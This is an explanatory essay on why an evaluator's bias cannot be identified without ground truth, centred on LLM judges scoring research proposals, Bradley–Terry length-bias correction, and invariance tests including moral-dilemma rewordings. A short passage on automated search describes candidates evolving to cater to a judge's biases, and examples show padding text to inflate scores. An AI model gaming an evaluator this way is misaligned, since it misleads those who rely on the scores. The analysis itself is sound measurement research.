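# Why evaluator bias cannot be identified when no ground truth exists

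## What is evaluator bias when nobody knows the right answer?

Evaluator bias is the systematic part of the error that a person, panel or machine makes when scoring something. Averaging many of the evaluator's scores for the same item does not remove it. The usual way to find it is to compare scores with correct answers. When no correct answers are available, that comparison is impossible, and it is much less clear what anyone can know about the bias.

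Suppose a research group has an AI model write a thousand research proposals and asks a second model to score each one from 0 to 100 for scientific quality. The second model is an LLM judge, which is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) used to score or compare outputs. The group publishes the ranking, and the top proposal has a score of 91. Because nobody ever carries out any of the proposals, no experiment will show whether that one is the best of the thousand or an ordinary proposal written in a style that the judge overrates.

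### The parts of a score

Statistics courses teach a simple model of measurement that fits this case. DePaul University's *Ideal Measurement Model* writes a measurement as the true value plus random error plus bias. For an evaluator's score the same model reads

s = q + b + e

where s is the score, q is the quality of the item (the true value the evaluator is meant to measure), b is the bias and e is the noise, which changes from one scoring of the same item to the next. Over many repeats e averages to zero, because any error that lasts belongs to b by definition.

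Suppose a proposal has a quality of 60, but nobody knows this. It is long and confidently written, and the judge overrates such proposals by 12 points. Five runs of the judge give 69, 75, 71, 74 and 71. The noise in those runs (−3, +3, −1, +2 and −1) averages to zero, so the mean score is 72, which is q + b. A second proposal, tersely written, has a quality of 66 and a bias of only 1, so its scores average 67. The judge ranks the first proposal 5 points above the second, although the second is 6 points better. If the judge had overrated both by 12, the ranking would have been correct, so bias can distort a ranking only when it differs from item to item.

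The line between b and e is less fixed than the equation suggests. In *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems* (1963), Churchill Eisenhart, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, wrote about laboratory instruments. He insisted that people must decide which variations in procedure, equipment and observers count as repeating the same measurement before they speak of a process's precision. With an LLM judge, a repeat might mean running an identical prompt again, rewording the instructions, or changing the order of the proposals. Suppose the judge gives a few extra points to whichever proposal comes first. Those points are bias if the operator always uses the same order, but they become noise and average out if the operator shuffles the order on every run.

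Eisenhart also described bias as a tendency to measure something other than what was intended, so bias depends on what the evaluator was meant to measure. The "quality" of a research proposal could mean its chance of working, the size of the benefit if it works, or its originality. A judge that scored originality perfectly would still be a biased measure of benefit. Until someone specifies which of these q stands for, neither q nor b has a definite value.

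### The target seen from behind

The difference between noise and bias matters a great deal when the truth is unknown. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates it with four imaginary teams of five friends at a shooting range. Each team shares a rifle, and each person fires one shot. Team A's shots cluster tightly on the bullseye. Team B's cluster just as tightly but off to one side, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Team C's scatter widely around the centre, and Team D's scatter widely and off to one side.

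From the back of the targets, an observer sees the bullet holes but not the bullseye. The observer can still easily see that C and D are noisy and that A and B are not, but cannot tell whether A or B is closer to the bullseye.

The judge's five scores are like holes in a target seen from behind, where the bullseye isn't visible. We can calculate their mean, 72, and their standard deviation, about 2.4 points, from the scores alone. The bias is the distance from that mean to the true quality of 60, so we can't calculate it without knowing the true quality.

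Kahneman and his co-authors rely on this property because many of the judgments they study have answers that are "unknown or even unknowable". One can study how far doctors disagree about a patient without knowing what the patient has, or how far film executives disagree about the market for a film even if no studio ever made it. The film example is very close to the position of the thousand proposals. Kahneman and his co-authors usually mean disagreement between people, though, so what counts as bias in the equation depends on who the evaluator is. A doctor's habitual pessimism is bias if the evaluator is that doctor alone, but it is part of the scatter if the evaluator is the hospital's whole staff and a patient gets whichever doctor is on duty. Pessimism that all the doctors share is bias in both cases.

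A tight cluster can be inaccurate, as Team B's is. An LLM judge that returned exactly 72 on every run would have no measurable noise and could still be 12 points wrong.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

More scoring reduces the error from noise. With a spread of 2.4 points, the average of five independent runs estimates q + b with a typical error of about 1.1 points, and the average of 500 runs has a typical error of about 0.1. With enough runs, anyone can estimate the 72 as precisely as they like. But 500 runs are no better than five for determining whether the 72 consists of 60 and 12, since 72 + 0 and 80 − 8 give the same average.

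Economists call this second kind of difficulty a failure of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the term's many uses, defines an unknown quantity as identified if unlimited data of the type one has, together with the model's assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The question of identification comes before the choice of statistical method, because no method can recover a value that unlimited data would leave undetermined.

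In a classic example about supply and demand, Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, considered an economist who repeatedly records the price and quantity sold of a good. Each record is the point where a demand line and a supply line cross, and both lines shift for reasons the economist does not see. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation, and presents the mixture as the demand equation. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false one. If the model allows the mixture's slope, the economist cannot detect the fraud, however many prices and quantities they analyze.

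Data on something that directly affects only supply can expose a false demand equation. Suppose the good is a crop, and rainfall affects how much farmers supply but has no direct effect on how much people want to buy. A demand equation with some supply mixed into it would then include rainfall, which the model excludes from demand. So the demand equation is identified, though the supply equation still is not. This result holds only if the assumption about rainfall is correct and rainfall does influence supply. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, makes a general point that applies directly to evaluators. Larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers can already make, while new kinds of inference need new knowledge or a new way of collecting data.

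Manski also stressed that identification comes in degrees. One of his cases is a survey in which some people decline to report their income. Suppose 1,000 people receive a survey, 800 answer, and 480 of those report an income above some line. The share of all 1,000 above the line is then between 48%, if none of the 200 who didn't answer are above it, and 68%, if all of them are. Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the survey can't narrow that range, and a survey of a million people with the same refusal rate would give the same range.

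Three terms cover the possibilities:

- A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data and the stated assumptions fix a single value for it.
- It is *partially identified* if they narrow it to a range or set of values, which is then the identified set.
- It is *unidentified* if they leave open everything that was possible at the start.

For the first proposal, repeated scores identify the sum q + b and the spread of the noise, but not q or b separately. If we assume that the judge's bias on any item is at most 15 points in either direction, then q is partially identified and lies between 57 and 87. Assuming a limit of 5 points narrows the range to 67 to 77, but this range excludes the true value of 60, and nobody could detect the mistake from the scores.

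### Ways for the truth to be missing

People say "there is no ground truth" about several different situations, and how much they can learn about the evaluator's bias depends on which situation they are in.

Sometimes the truth can be found, but checking it takes work. The work can be very small, and *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of a calculation that a calculator can confirm, a mathematical proof that proof-checking software can go through, and a web address that a reader can click. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that AI systems are easiest to train on tasks like these, where everyone agrees what a good solution is and checking one is quick. At the other extreme, an expert may need weeks to find out whether a long technical argument is sound. In both cases, someone can find out q for some of the items and compare it with the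 scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore treats human-labelled data as a requirement for correcting an LLM judge's errors. However, a human label is a score from another evaluator, so it can stand in for the truth only if that person is in a position to know it.

In other cases the right answer arrives late, as it will for a forecast about 2060. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common argument that research ideas are similar, because even peer review often fails to show how much an idea will matter, and only time does. A later answer doesn't help someone who has to choose between ideas now. They can check how the evaluator did on older questions that have since been resolved, but then they are assuming that its errors on new questions resemble its errors on old ones. Manski's warning about extrapolation applies here. Data can show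 that a model is wrong only within the range they cover, so a failure outside that range can't be detected until someone collects data there.

The thousand proposals belong to a third situation, in which a right answer exists but nobody will ever observe it. Each proposal would have had some outcome if a laboratory had tried it, but no laboratory will. Often only a decision to fund the work separates this situation from the costly case. If a funder paid for laboratories to try twenty of the proposals, the quality of those twenty could be checked, while the quality of the other 980 would remain unknown.

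Finally, there may be no fact to observe, as when evaluators judge how good a poem is or whether it is acceptable to break a promise to a dying friend. In *Book Review* (2021), the economist John Kay sums up the central claim of *Noise* as a world of "bullseyes waiting to be hit", but that picture may be wrong for questions like these. *Signal failure*, a review in Prospect, quotes the book's caveat that the concept of error depends on a true value and is far harder to apply to evaluative judgments, then asks what a good shot would be if there were no bullseye. Without a true value, the equation has no q from which to measure b.

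When nobody knows the right answer, an evaluator can still be called biased relative to some other standard, as long as that standard is stated. One candidate is the evaluator's own considered judgment, meaning the score it would settle on after more time, more information and hearing the objections. Another is the view of a stated group. Suppose an LLM judge's quick scores for the acceptability of some act average 40, its scores after working through the arguments on both sides settle at 55, and a survey of adults in Norway gives an average of 48. The quick scores are then 15 points too low by the first standard and 8 points too low by the second. Both figures are legitimate, and a standard like the survey average has the practical advantage that one can pay to obtain it. But they support a weaker claim, because neither figure measures an error about how acceptable the act really is.

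Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have right answers. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, so a moral evaluator's bias is a real quantity, though nobody can observe it directly. Their opponents deny that there are such facts, and for them the bias does not exist until someone names a standard. Eisenhart thought that even a physical magnitude has no useful "true value" apart from the purposes for which people need it, so ethics is not the only field where the standard has to be stated.

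### LLM judges and automated search

Committees have long awarded grants and prizes under these conditions, but machines now do more of the judging. An LLM judge either compares several outputs and picks the best or grades each one separately. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), it can return a score, a ranking or a label, along with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Developers use such judges to compare AI models, to produce training data, and as reward models, whose scores are used to train another model. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives cost as the main attraction, since an LLM judge is orders of magnitude cheaper than a human annotator. The paper also lists selecting "the papers worth a human read" as a use, which is similar to ranking proposals. It describes LLM judges as both noisy, with verdicts that change between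 runs and paraphrases, and systematically biased, for instance towards longer or better-formatted answers.

An automated search program generates candidate solutions, uses an evaluator to score them, keeps the best, makes variations on those, and repeats. The well-known early systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, worked on problems where a computer could score candidates objectively, by timing a piece of code or checking a mathematical construction. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced that objective scorer with an LLM judge, to extend search to tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. The system first breaks a request into yes-or-no requirements. The judge marks each candidate against them, the better-scoring half become parents of the next round, and the judge's comments guide the changes.

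Breaking the request into small questions is meant to reduce the random error e by making the scores steadier. It may not reduce the bias b, because a judge can answer narrow questions consistently and wrongly. Zhao and colleagues say such a search might evolve solutions that cater to the judge's biases without being any better. The loop selects on the score s, which can be high because the candidate is good, because it had a lucky run, or because the judge overrates something about it. Rescoring the survivors will catch the lucky runs.

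## Why can more ratings not reveal the bias?

Xu and colleagues prove that when every item has its own unknown quality, verdicts alone cannot determine how much to subtract for the bias that rescoring leaves behind. Suppose a judge seems to favour long proposals. A researcher could record the length of each one, collect many verdicts, and fit a statistical model to estimate how much the judge rewards length, but the verdicts would not determine that amount, however many there were. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends including terms for answer length and presentation order in the model that turns verdicts into a ranking.

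### A model of pairwise verdicts

The proof is about judges that compare items two at a time. The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each item a number θ for its quality, and the chance that item a beats item b depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(a beats b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap in θ between two items into the probability that one beats the other. Each item wins half the time when there is no gap, and the better item wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. So θ measures the same thing as q in the score equation, on a different scale.

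To allow for bias, Xu and colleagues study a version with two more terms:

P(a beats b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here x is a presentation feature, for instance 1 for a long item and 0 for a short one. The weight c is how strongly that feature sways the judge, so the bias of an item is cx, and κ is the judge's preference for whichever item comes first. If c is 1.5, a long item gets a bonus of 1.5 against a short one, but the bonus cancels between two long items. A program that fits this model to thousands of verdicts will print a value for every θ, for c and for κ, and the θ values will appear free of the length bias.

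### Two explanations of the same verdicts

Suppose someone proposes different values. They raise the quality of every long item by some amount δ and reduce the judge's weight on length by the same δ, so that θ becomes θ + δx and c becomes c − δ. The expression inside σ is now

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ

The new qualities add δ(x_a − x_b) to the original expression and the new weight subtracts it, so the total is unchanged for any pair of items and any δ. Every possible verdict therefore has the same probability under both sets of values, and no collection of verdicts can be evidence for one set over the other.

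The comparisons identify only the sum θ + cx, which Xu and colleagues call the apparent quality. They identify it only up to a constant, since adding 10 to every item's apparent quality changes no gap between items, but this doesn't affect the ranking. In a pool of 30 items, the model has 32 unknowns (30 qualities, c and κ), and the comparisons can fix only 30 combinations of them.

Suppose four research proposals have been compared so many times that we know their apparent qualities precisely. A and B are long, and C and D are short.

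| Proposal | Length | Apparent quality | True quality if c = 0 | True quality if c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | long | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | long | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | short | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the judge ignores length, A is the best proposal. If it gives long proposals a bonus of 1.5, C is the best. Leaving aside the order of presentation, A beats C in 73% of comparisons either way, because the gap between their scores is 1 in both cases (3 − 2 without the bonus and 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 with it). The two explanations also predict the same rates for the other five pairs. A million more comparisons of A with C would measure the 73% more exactly, but would not show which explanation is correct.

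The verdicts do establish that A is better than B and C is better than D, whatever c is, because the length bonus cancels within each pair. A is better than C only if c is below 1. These conclusions depend on the model's assumption that the judge gives every long proposal the same bonus. If the bias can differ freely from item to item, as it can in s = q + b + e, the verdicts don't determine the order of A and B either.

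The position term κ doesn't have this problem, because an operator can show the same two proposals in both orders. *BayesJudge* (2026) makes the same point in its own model, where a judge's preference for an item is confounded with its preference for a slot unless both orders are shown. Changing the order doesn't change a proposal's length, so separating c would take something like a long and a short version of the same proposal.

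Leaderboards of AI models can show how answer length affects verdicts, but calling that effect a bias still takes an assumption. In the approach that *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* describes, comparisons can show the effect because θ belongs to a whole model instead of a single answer, and one model writes both long and short answers. The assumption is needed because a model may write more when it has more to say, and those longer answers may be better.

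### Twenty-six times more comparisons

Xu and colleagues also checked the result numerically, using four openly available language models as judges. They built 48 pools of 16 to 80 short factual answers, and a judge compared every pair in a pool in both orders. This took 240 comparisons in the smallest pools and 6,320 in the largest.

For each pool they tried nine values of c, spread over a range two units wide. At each value they refitted all the qualities and recorded how probable the best fit made the observed verdicts. The difference between the best and worst of the nine, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), shows how much evidence the verdicts provide about c. A difference of 1 nat means that the better value makes the data about 2.7 times as probable, and a difference of 10 nats means about 22,000 times. The difference was 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools, even though the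 largest had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

The test must refit the qualities whenever c changes. An earlier version changed c while holding the qualities fixed, and the fit became much worse. This happened only because the qualities couldn't adjust, so it isn't evidence about the judge.

The algebra guarantees the experiment's result, so verdicts from coin flips would have produced the same zeros. We therefore can't learn anything about these four judges in particular from the zeros, but they do rule out the idea that the problem comes from small samples and fades with scale. Xu and colleagues don't claim the mathematics is new, and say their theorem would not surprise a psychometrician. They criticize people who correct LLM judges for reporting c as if they had measured it.

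### Where the corrected scores come from

The software still produces a single value of c, because models like this one usually include a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns that the researcher chooses before seeing any data. Xu and colleagues use a common choice. Each quality comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/λ, and c comes from another with variance τ². Once the verdicts have fixed the apparent qualities, written φ, the software looks for the c that makes c itself and the leftover qualities φ − cx jointly most plausible. The answer is

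ĉ = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

where N is the number of items, Cov(φ, x) measures how far apparent quality and length rise together, and Var(x) measures how much length varies. If the prior on c is weak, 1/τ² is close to zero and the formula reduces to Cov(φ, x)/Var(x). That is the slope of a line drawn through a plot of apparent quality against length. When items are simply long or short, the slope equals the average apparent quality of the long ones minus that of the short ones.

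So the correction counts that whole difference as bias, apart from a little shrinkage. This is right if long and short items are equally good on average. If long items are better on average, the correction removes some of their real quality along with the bias.

In the example, the long proposals average 2.5 and the short ones 1.5, so a weak prior gives a ĉ of about 1. The settings Xu and colleagues mostly use, λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, give 0.91. Subtracting 0.91 from the long proposals' ratings puts A at 2.09 and B at 1.09, while C stays at 2 and D at 1, so A still ranks first. If the judge's true c is 1.5, the corrected ranking still puts the wrong proposal first. Changing the strength of the prior would not help, because the formula never gives a ĉ above 1 for these four proposals.

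More items can make a wrong estimate of c look precise. The same prior gives ĉ a standard deviation of 1/√(λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²), which is 0.95 for the four proposals. With 4,000 proposals in the same proportions, it would be 0.03, and the software would report c as 1.00 ± 0.03 even though the true value might be 1.5. All of that precision comes from assuming that each proposal's quality is unrelated to its length.

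### When the correction helps and when it harms

Xu and colleagues designed their main experiment so that the assumption held. They assembled answers about the Moon from a bank of 12 true and 12 false statements, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They then padded about half the answers with authoritative-sounding but empty clauses, keeping the padding almost uncorrelated with quality. Each pool had 30 answers, of which five were entirely correct. The judge Llama-3.1-8B found on average 50% of those five without the correction and 82% with it. Four other cheap judges gained between 20 and 27 percentage points. Most of the stronger judges already found all five without the correction. For a simulated judge with no bias, the correction lowered the share found from 86% to 79%.

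In further simulations, where quality and length rose together, correcting helped less as the correlation grew, and past a certain point it did harm. That threshold was a correlation of 0.50 in the baseline setting. Across the other settings it ranged from 0.22, when the true bias was weak (c = 0.5) or the pool had only 15 items, to 0.60, when the true bias was strong (c = 3). It was presumably higher for a strong bias because removing a large bias is worth losing some real information about quality. Someone without ground truth knows neither the true bias nor the true correlation, so they can't tell whether correcting will help or do harm.

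Results on existing datasets were mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, a dataset of 419 pairs of answers with a gold label for the better one. In 319 of the pairs, the worse answer departs from the instruction but often has superficial appeal. On one group of 134 such pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40%, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the gold labels from 58% to 86% on that group, and from 63% to 80% on another group of 46 pairs.

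But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they used gold labels to fit this correction. The result shows that the judge's preference for length was misleading on these pairs, and that a correction can work when it is fitted to correct answers. It is not evidence that the prior alone would have produced the same correction.

The correction made the results worse on the other two datasets. For *SummEval* (2020), people rated machine-written summaries of news articles for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. Longer summaries tended to get higher ratings, and correcting for length reduced the share of top summaries recovered, from 52% to 43% over 20 articles. In Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, the share of the top two answers recovered fell from 58% to 52%.

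Xu and colleagues read these as cases where length is a legitimate sign of quality. They may well be right about the summaries, since a longer one can cover more of the article. But the standard in both cases is another evaluator. GPT-4 gives higher scores for detail, as they note, and SummEval's human raters may have liked length too. The losses show only that the correction moved the rankings away from those evaluators' opinions. Xu and colleagues advise testing any such correction on a small set of trusted labels before using it.

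### Preferences and irrationality

The same difficulty arises, in a more general form, in inferring what a person wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person with a reward function R and a planner p. R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, π = p(R), and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so the difficulty cannot come from a lack of data.

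Their theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. In the judging problem, R corresponds to quality and p to the evaluator's bias. This result is more general than the one about length because it puts no limit on the form the bias can take.

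An appendix to the paper has an example from poker. Alice holds a full house that only four tens would beat. Bob is unlikely to have four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These opposite preferences lead to the same call. In practice we would watch Alice play other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already rely on many assumptions about people when we interpret what they do.

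Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring simple explanations to contrived ones doesn't get around this impossibility result, though it often gets around similar ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of p and R that yields π contains enough information to compute π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that. In one, the person wants nothing and just acts out π. In another, the person is perfectly rational and always wants to do exactly what they are doing. Any sensible explanation can also be changed, with only a couple of extra minus signs, into one where the person has the opposite desires and acts against them.

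Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that it must contain a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This argument is weaker than the rest, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest. If human behaviour really does come from pursuing goals imperfectly, the sensible account might be the shortest program for that behaviour, and always choosing the shortest program would select it. But it would be only a few symbols shorter than its perverse counterpart, and differences that small depend on the programming language.

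For the four proposals, setting c = 0 gives the simplest judge, one with no bias, while setting c = 1 gives the simplest set of proposals, with only two levels of true quality (2, 1, 2 and 1). It isn't obvious which is simpler overall, and both are wrong if c is really 1.5.

### Are reasonable priors evidence?

A Bayesian can reply that this is the wrong standard, because nobody studies a judge in total ignorance. Researchers know from other tests that cheap LLM judges tend to favour wordy answers, and that an author can pad a proposal without improving it. Science always combines such knowledge with data, and a prior is a way of writing it down. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, cite a 1971 remark by Lindley that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach, since a proper prior always leads to a well-defined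 answer. They add that data can even shift beliefs about an unidentified quantity when the prior links it to an identified one, which is how the formula for ĉ works. Everyday life also seems to support the reply. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

Untestable assumptions can also improve estimates. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives the example of an HIV study with 52 positive tests, 699 negative tests and 36 missing results. Depending on the missing results, the share of positives is anywhere from 6.6% to 11.2%. If results went missing at random, the best estimate is 6.9%. Gustafson tried a prior that gives this assumption a 50% chance of being true. Across hypothetical populations where the assumption held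 half the time, this prior reduced the typical error by 16% compared with not making the assumption. Where it never held, the prior increased the error by 12%. So a plausible assumption can help, but only if assumptions of that kind are true often enough. When nobody can check an evaluator's answers, there is no record of how often they are true.

In the HIV example, the data raised the probability of the assumption from 50% to 79%. This is misleading, because the results alone cannot test the assumption. The rise depended only on how many results were missing, which the two halves of the prior happened to predict differently, and not on whether the people with missing results had HIV.

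*Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) shows where the Bayesian reply falls short. It splits a prior into two parts. The first covers what the data identify, here the apparent qualities, and data revise it. The second covers how apparent quality divides into quality and bias, and data never revise it, because every division fits them equally well. Suppose one researcher, given the apparent qualities of the four proposals, would assign an 80% chance to c = 0 and a 20% chance to c = 1.5, and a colleague would do the reverse. After a million comparisons, both will know the apparent qualities, but the first will be 80% sure that A is best and the second 80% sure that C is. Another million comparisons will not bring them any closer. The paper suggests reporting the whole range of answers that such priors allow. With no restriction on c, the probability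 that A is best ranges from 0 to 1.

Background knowledge can be evidence, as the reply says, but it is only as good as its source, and further ratings do not strengthen it. If someone has tested the judge on answers of known quality and found a c near 1.5, that test supports a correction, provided the judge treats research proposals the same way. If the prior is just a default bell curve centred on zero, the corrected ranking depends on the assumption that long proposals are on average no better than short ones. That is doubtful for research, where some proposals are long because the author padded them and others because the author worked out the control experiments and the ways the idea could fail.

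## Which biases can be detected without the right answers?

If someone changes an item in a way that cannot alter its quality, and its score moves anyway, the evaluator is biased. Suppose a researcher takes one of the thousand proposals, adds an empty but confident sentence to each paragraph, and has the judge score both versions many times. The average rises from 61 to 72. The science is the same in both versions, so quality can't explain the 11 points. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the condition that an unbiased judge satisfies as

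E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where x is the item, T is a change that preserves its facts and logic, and E is the average over repeated scores.

In the equation s = q + b + e, averaging removes e, and subtracting one version's score from the other's removes q, leaving the difference between the two biases. An 11-point difference could mean that the judge overrates the padded version by 11 points and gets the plain one right, overrates them by 20 and 9, or underrates only the plain one by 11. This comparison, known as an invariance test, therefore measures how much a feature changes the bias, not the total bias in either version's score.

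*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated such tests for 12 suspected biases of LLM judges. In one example, a judge chooses between two solutions to a vector calculation, and a language model then adds an invented book citation to the weaker one. If the judge switches to the weaker solution when it chooses again, the citation may have influenced it, or it may have switched by chance. Ye and colleagues therefore also rerun the judge on the unchanged pair to measure how often its verdict changes without the citation.

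### Swapping the order

Position bias is the easiest bias to detect, because reading a proposal first doesn't make it any better. As before, φ is a proposal's apparent quality. When A comes first, the log-odds that A beats C (the expression inside σ) are φ_A − φ_C + κ. When C comes first, the log-odds that C beats A are φ_C − φ_A + κ. Adding the two cancels both qualities and leaves 2κ. If A wins 88% of the time and C wins 50% of the time when each comes first, the log-odds are 2 and 0, so the position bias κ is 1.

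Xu and colleagues estimated κ for 15 judges and found that some favoured the first answer and others the second. DeepSeek-chat had a κ of −2.40, so it would choose the first of two equally good answers only 8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a κ of 1.42 and would choose the first about 81% of the time. It still found all the best answers, because it saw every pair in both orders and the preference cancelled out. But swapping the order removes only position bias. Five of the cheaper judges also favoured elaborate answers, and the share of top answers they found stayed at 61% even with a majority vote over both orders.

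Such a swap can't test for a judge's preference for certain content. Suppose a judge scores machine-learning proposals higher than soil-chemistry ones. Moving a proposal from one field to the other would create a different proposal, with its own quality. The gap in scores might therefore reflect prejudice, or the machine-learning proposals might be better. The same problem applies to a preference for ambitious ideas or for a particular theory.

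### Writing the same content twice

Length is harder to vary than order but much easier to vary than subject matter. Xu and colleagues' *paired rendering design* uses two versions of each answer, one terse (x = 0) and one elaborate (x = 1), and assumes that both have the same quality θ. The weight c then follows in three steps:

1. The judge compares the two versions with the elaborate one first. The log-odds that the elaborate one wins are θ − θ + c(1 − 0) + κ, which is c + κ.
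2. The judge compares them again with the terse one first. The log-odds that the terse one wins are −c + κ.
3. Half the difference between these two numbers is c, and half their sum is κ.

If the elaborate version wins 88% of the time when it comes first, and the terse version wins 27% of the time when it comes first, the log-odds are 2 and −1. So c is 1.5 and κ is 0.5.

The long and short versions of an item share one quality θ, so raising it for the long version also raises it for the short one. Lowering the length bias c to match offsets the increase only for the long version, so the predictions no longer stay the same.

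In the earlier example of four proposals, the verdicts could not show whether A or C was better. Suppose the researcher writes a shorter version of A with the same scientific content. Leaving aside the order of presentation, the shorter version will beat C 73% of the time if the judge ignores length, and 38% of the time if c is 1.5. A few dozen comparisons between the shorter version and C would probably be enough to distinguish these two cases, which even a million comparisons of the original proposals could not do.

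Xu and colleagues tried the design on their answers about the Moon. Each content was a list of six statements, and the elaborate version added the same kind of empty clause as before to every statement. Each pool had 30 answers, two versions of each of 15 contents. Four openly available models judged 24 pools, giving 20,880 verdicts. Xu and colleagues then fitted the verdicts in two ways. The verdicts again provided no evidence about c when each version had its own quality, but some values of c fitted the verdicts better than others when the two versions of a content shared one quality.

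The 48 pools were the ones from the experiment described earlier, which had ignored the pairing. The number of contents also varied, from 8 to 40.

| Contents in the pool | Evidence about c, separate qualities (nats) | Evidence about c, shared quality (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

With 172.7 nats, the best of the nine values of c makes the verdicts about 10⁷⁵ times as probable as the worst.

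Both columns come from the same verdicts, but the second analysis also uses the fact that certain answers share their content. The design assumes that the added clauses leave quality unchanged, although Xu and colleagues say it restores identification instead of adding an assumption. Assuming unchanged quality is much easier to defend than the usual correction's assumption that long and short answers are equally good on average, because a reader can compare two versions of one answer and check that the substance is the same.

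A prior can still distort the estimate, but the researcher can now control how much. With 40 contents, the setting Xu and colleagues mostly use (λ = 1) moved the estimate of c an average of 0.30 away from the value that the verdicts alone support. A weaker prior (λ = 0.2) reduced this shift to 0.09.

A harder problem is that c measures the judge's reaction to only one way of making an answer longer. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of equally good answers, it chose the elaborate one every time, but it penalized answers padded with obvious filler. Some research proposals are long because they describe control experiments, and a judge may react to those in a third way. Anyone who uses the measured c to correct the original ranking assumes that the judge reacts to naturally long proposals as it does to the rewritten ones.

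### Moral questions asked in two ways

Invariance tests are especially useful for moral questions, where people disagree about the right answer and whether there is one. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how language models and people respond to realistic dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four studies. In the first, four models and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than people did.

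That result alone doesn't show that the models were biased, since doing nothing may have been right. In the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models still leaned towards inaction (omission bias) and towards answering "no", while people's answers stayed relatively stable. The same pattern appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

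*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same paired method. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill the deer humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second. A model that answers "no" to both is not consistently favouring either outcome, and we can see this without knowing which outcome is right.

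Lee and colleagues gave 218 such pairs to eight models. The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also had the highest share with two "yes" answers, 23%, so it had a low omission bias but also a bias towards acting. The dilemmas were also atypical, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which a language model gave conflicting answers when answering from the standpoint of five ethical theories. The average omission bias was about 30% on these dilemmas, compared with 17% on a random sample of all their dilemmas.

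Answering "no" twice can also be principled. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone might think the driver should neither order a killing nor interfere with a friend's decision. The two answers are evidence of bias only if the deer's fate is all that matters. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that either acting or not acting is morally better.

The lean towards "no" is harder to defend, because a change of wording gives no moral reason for a different verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about those judgments could not be upheld.

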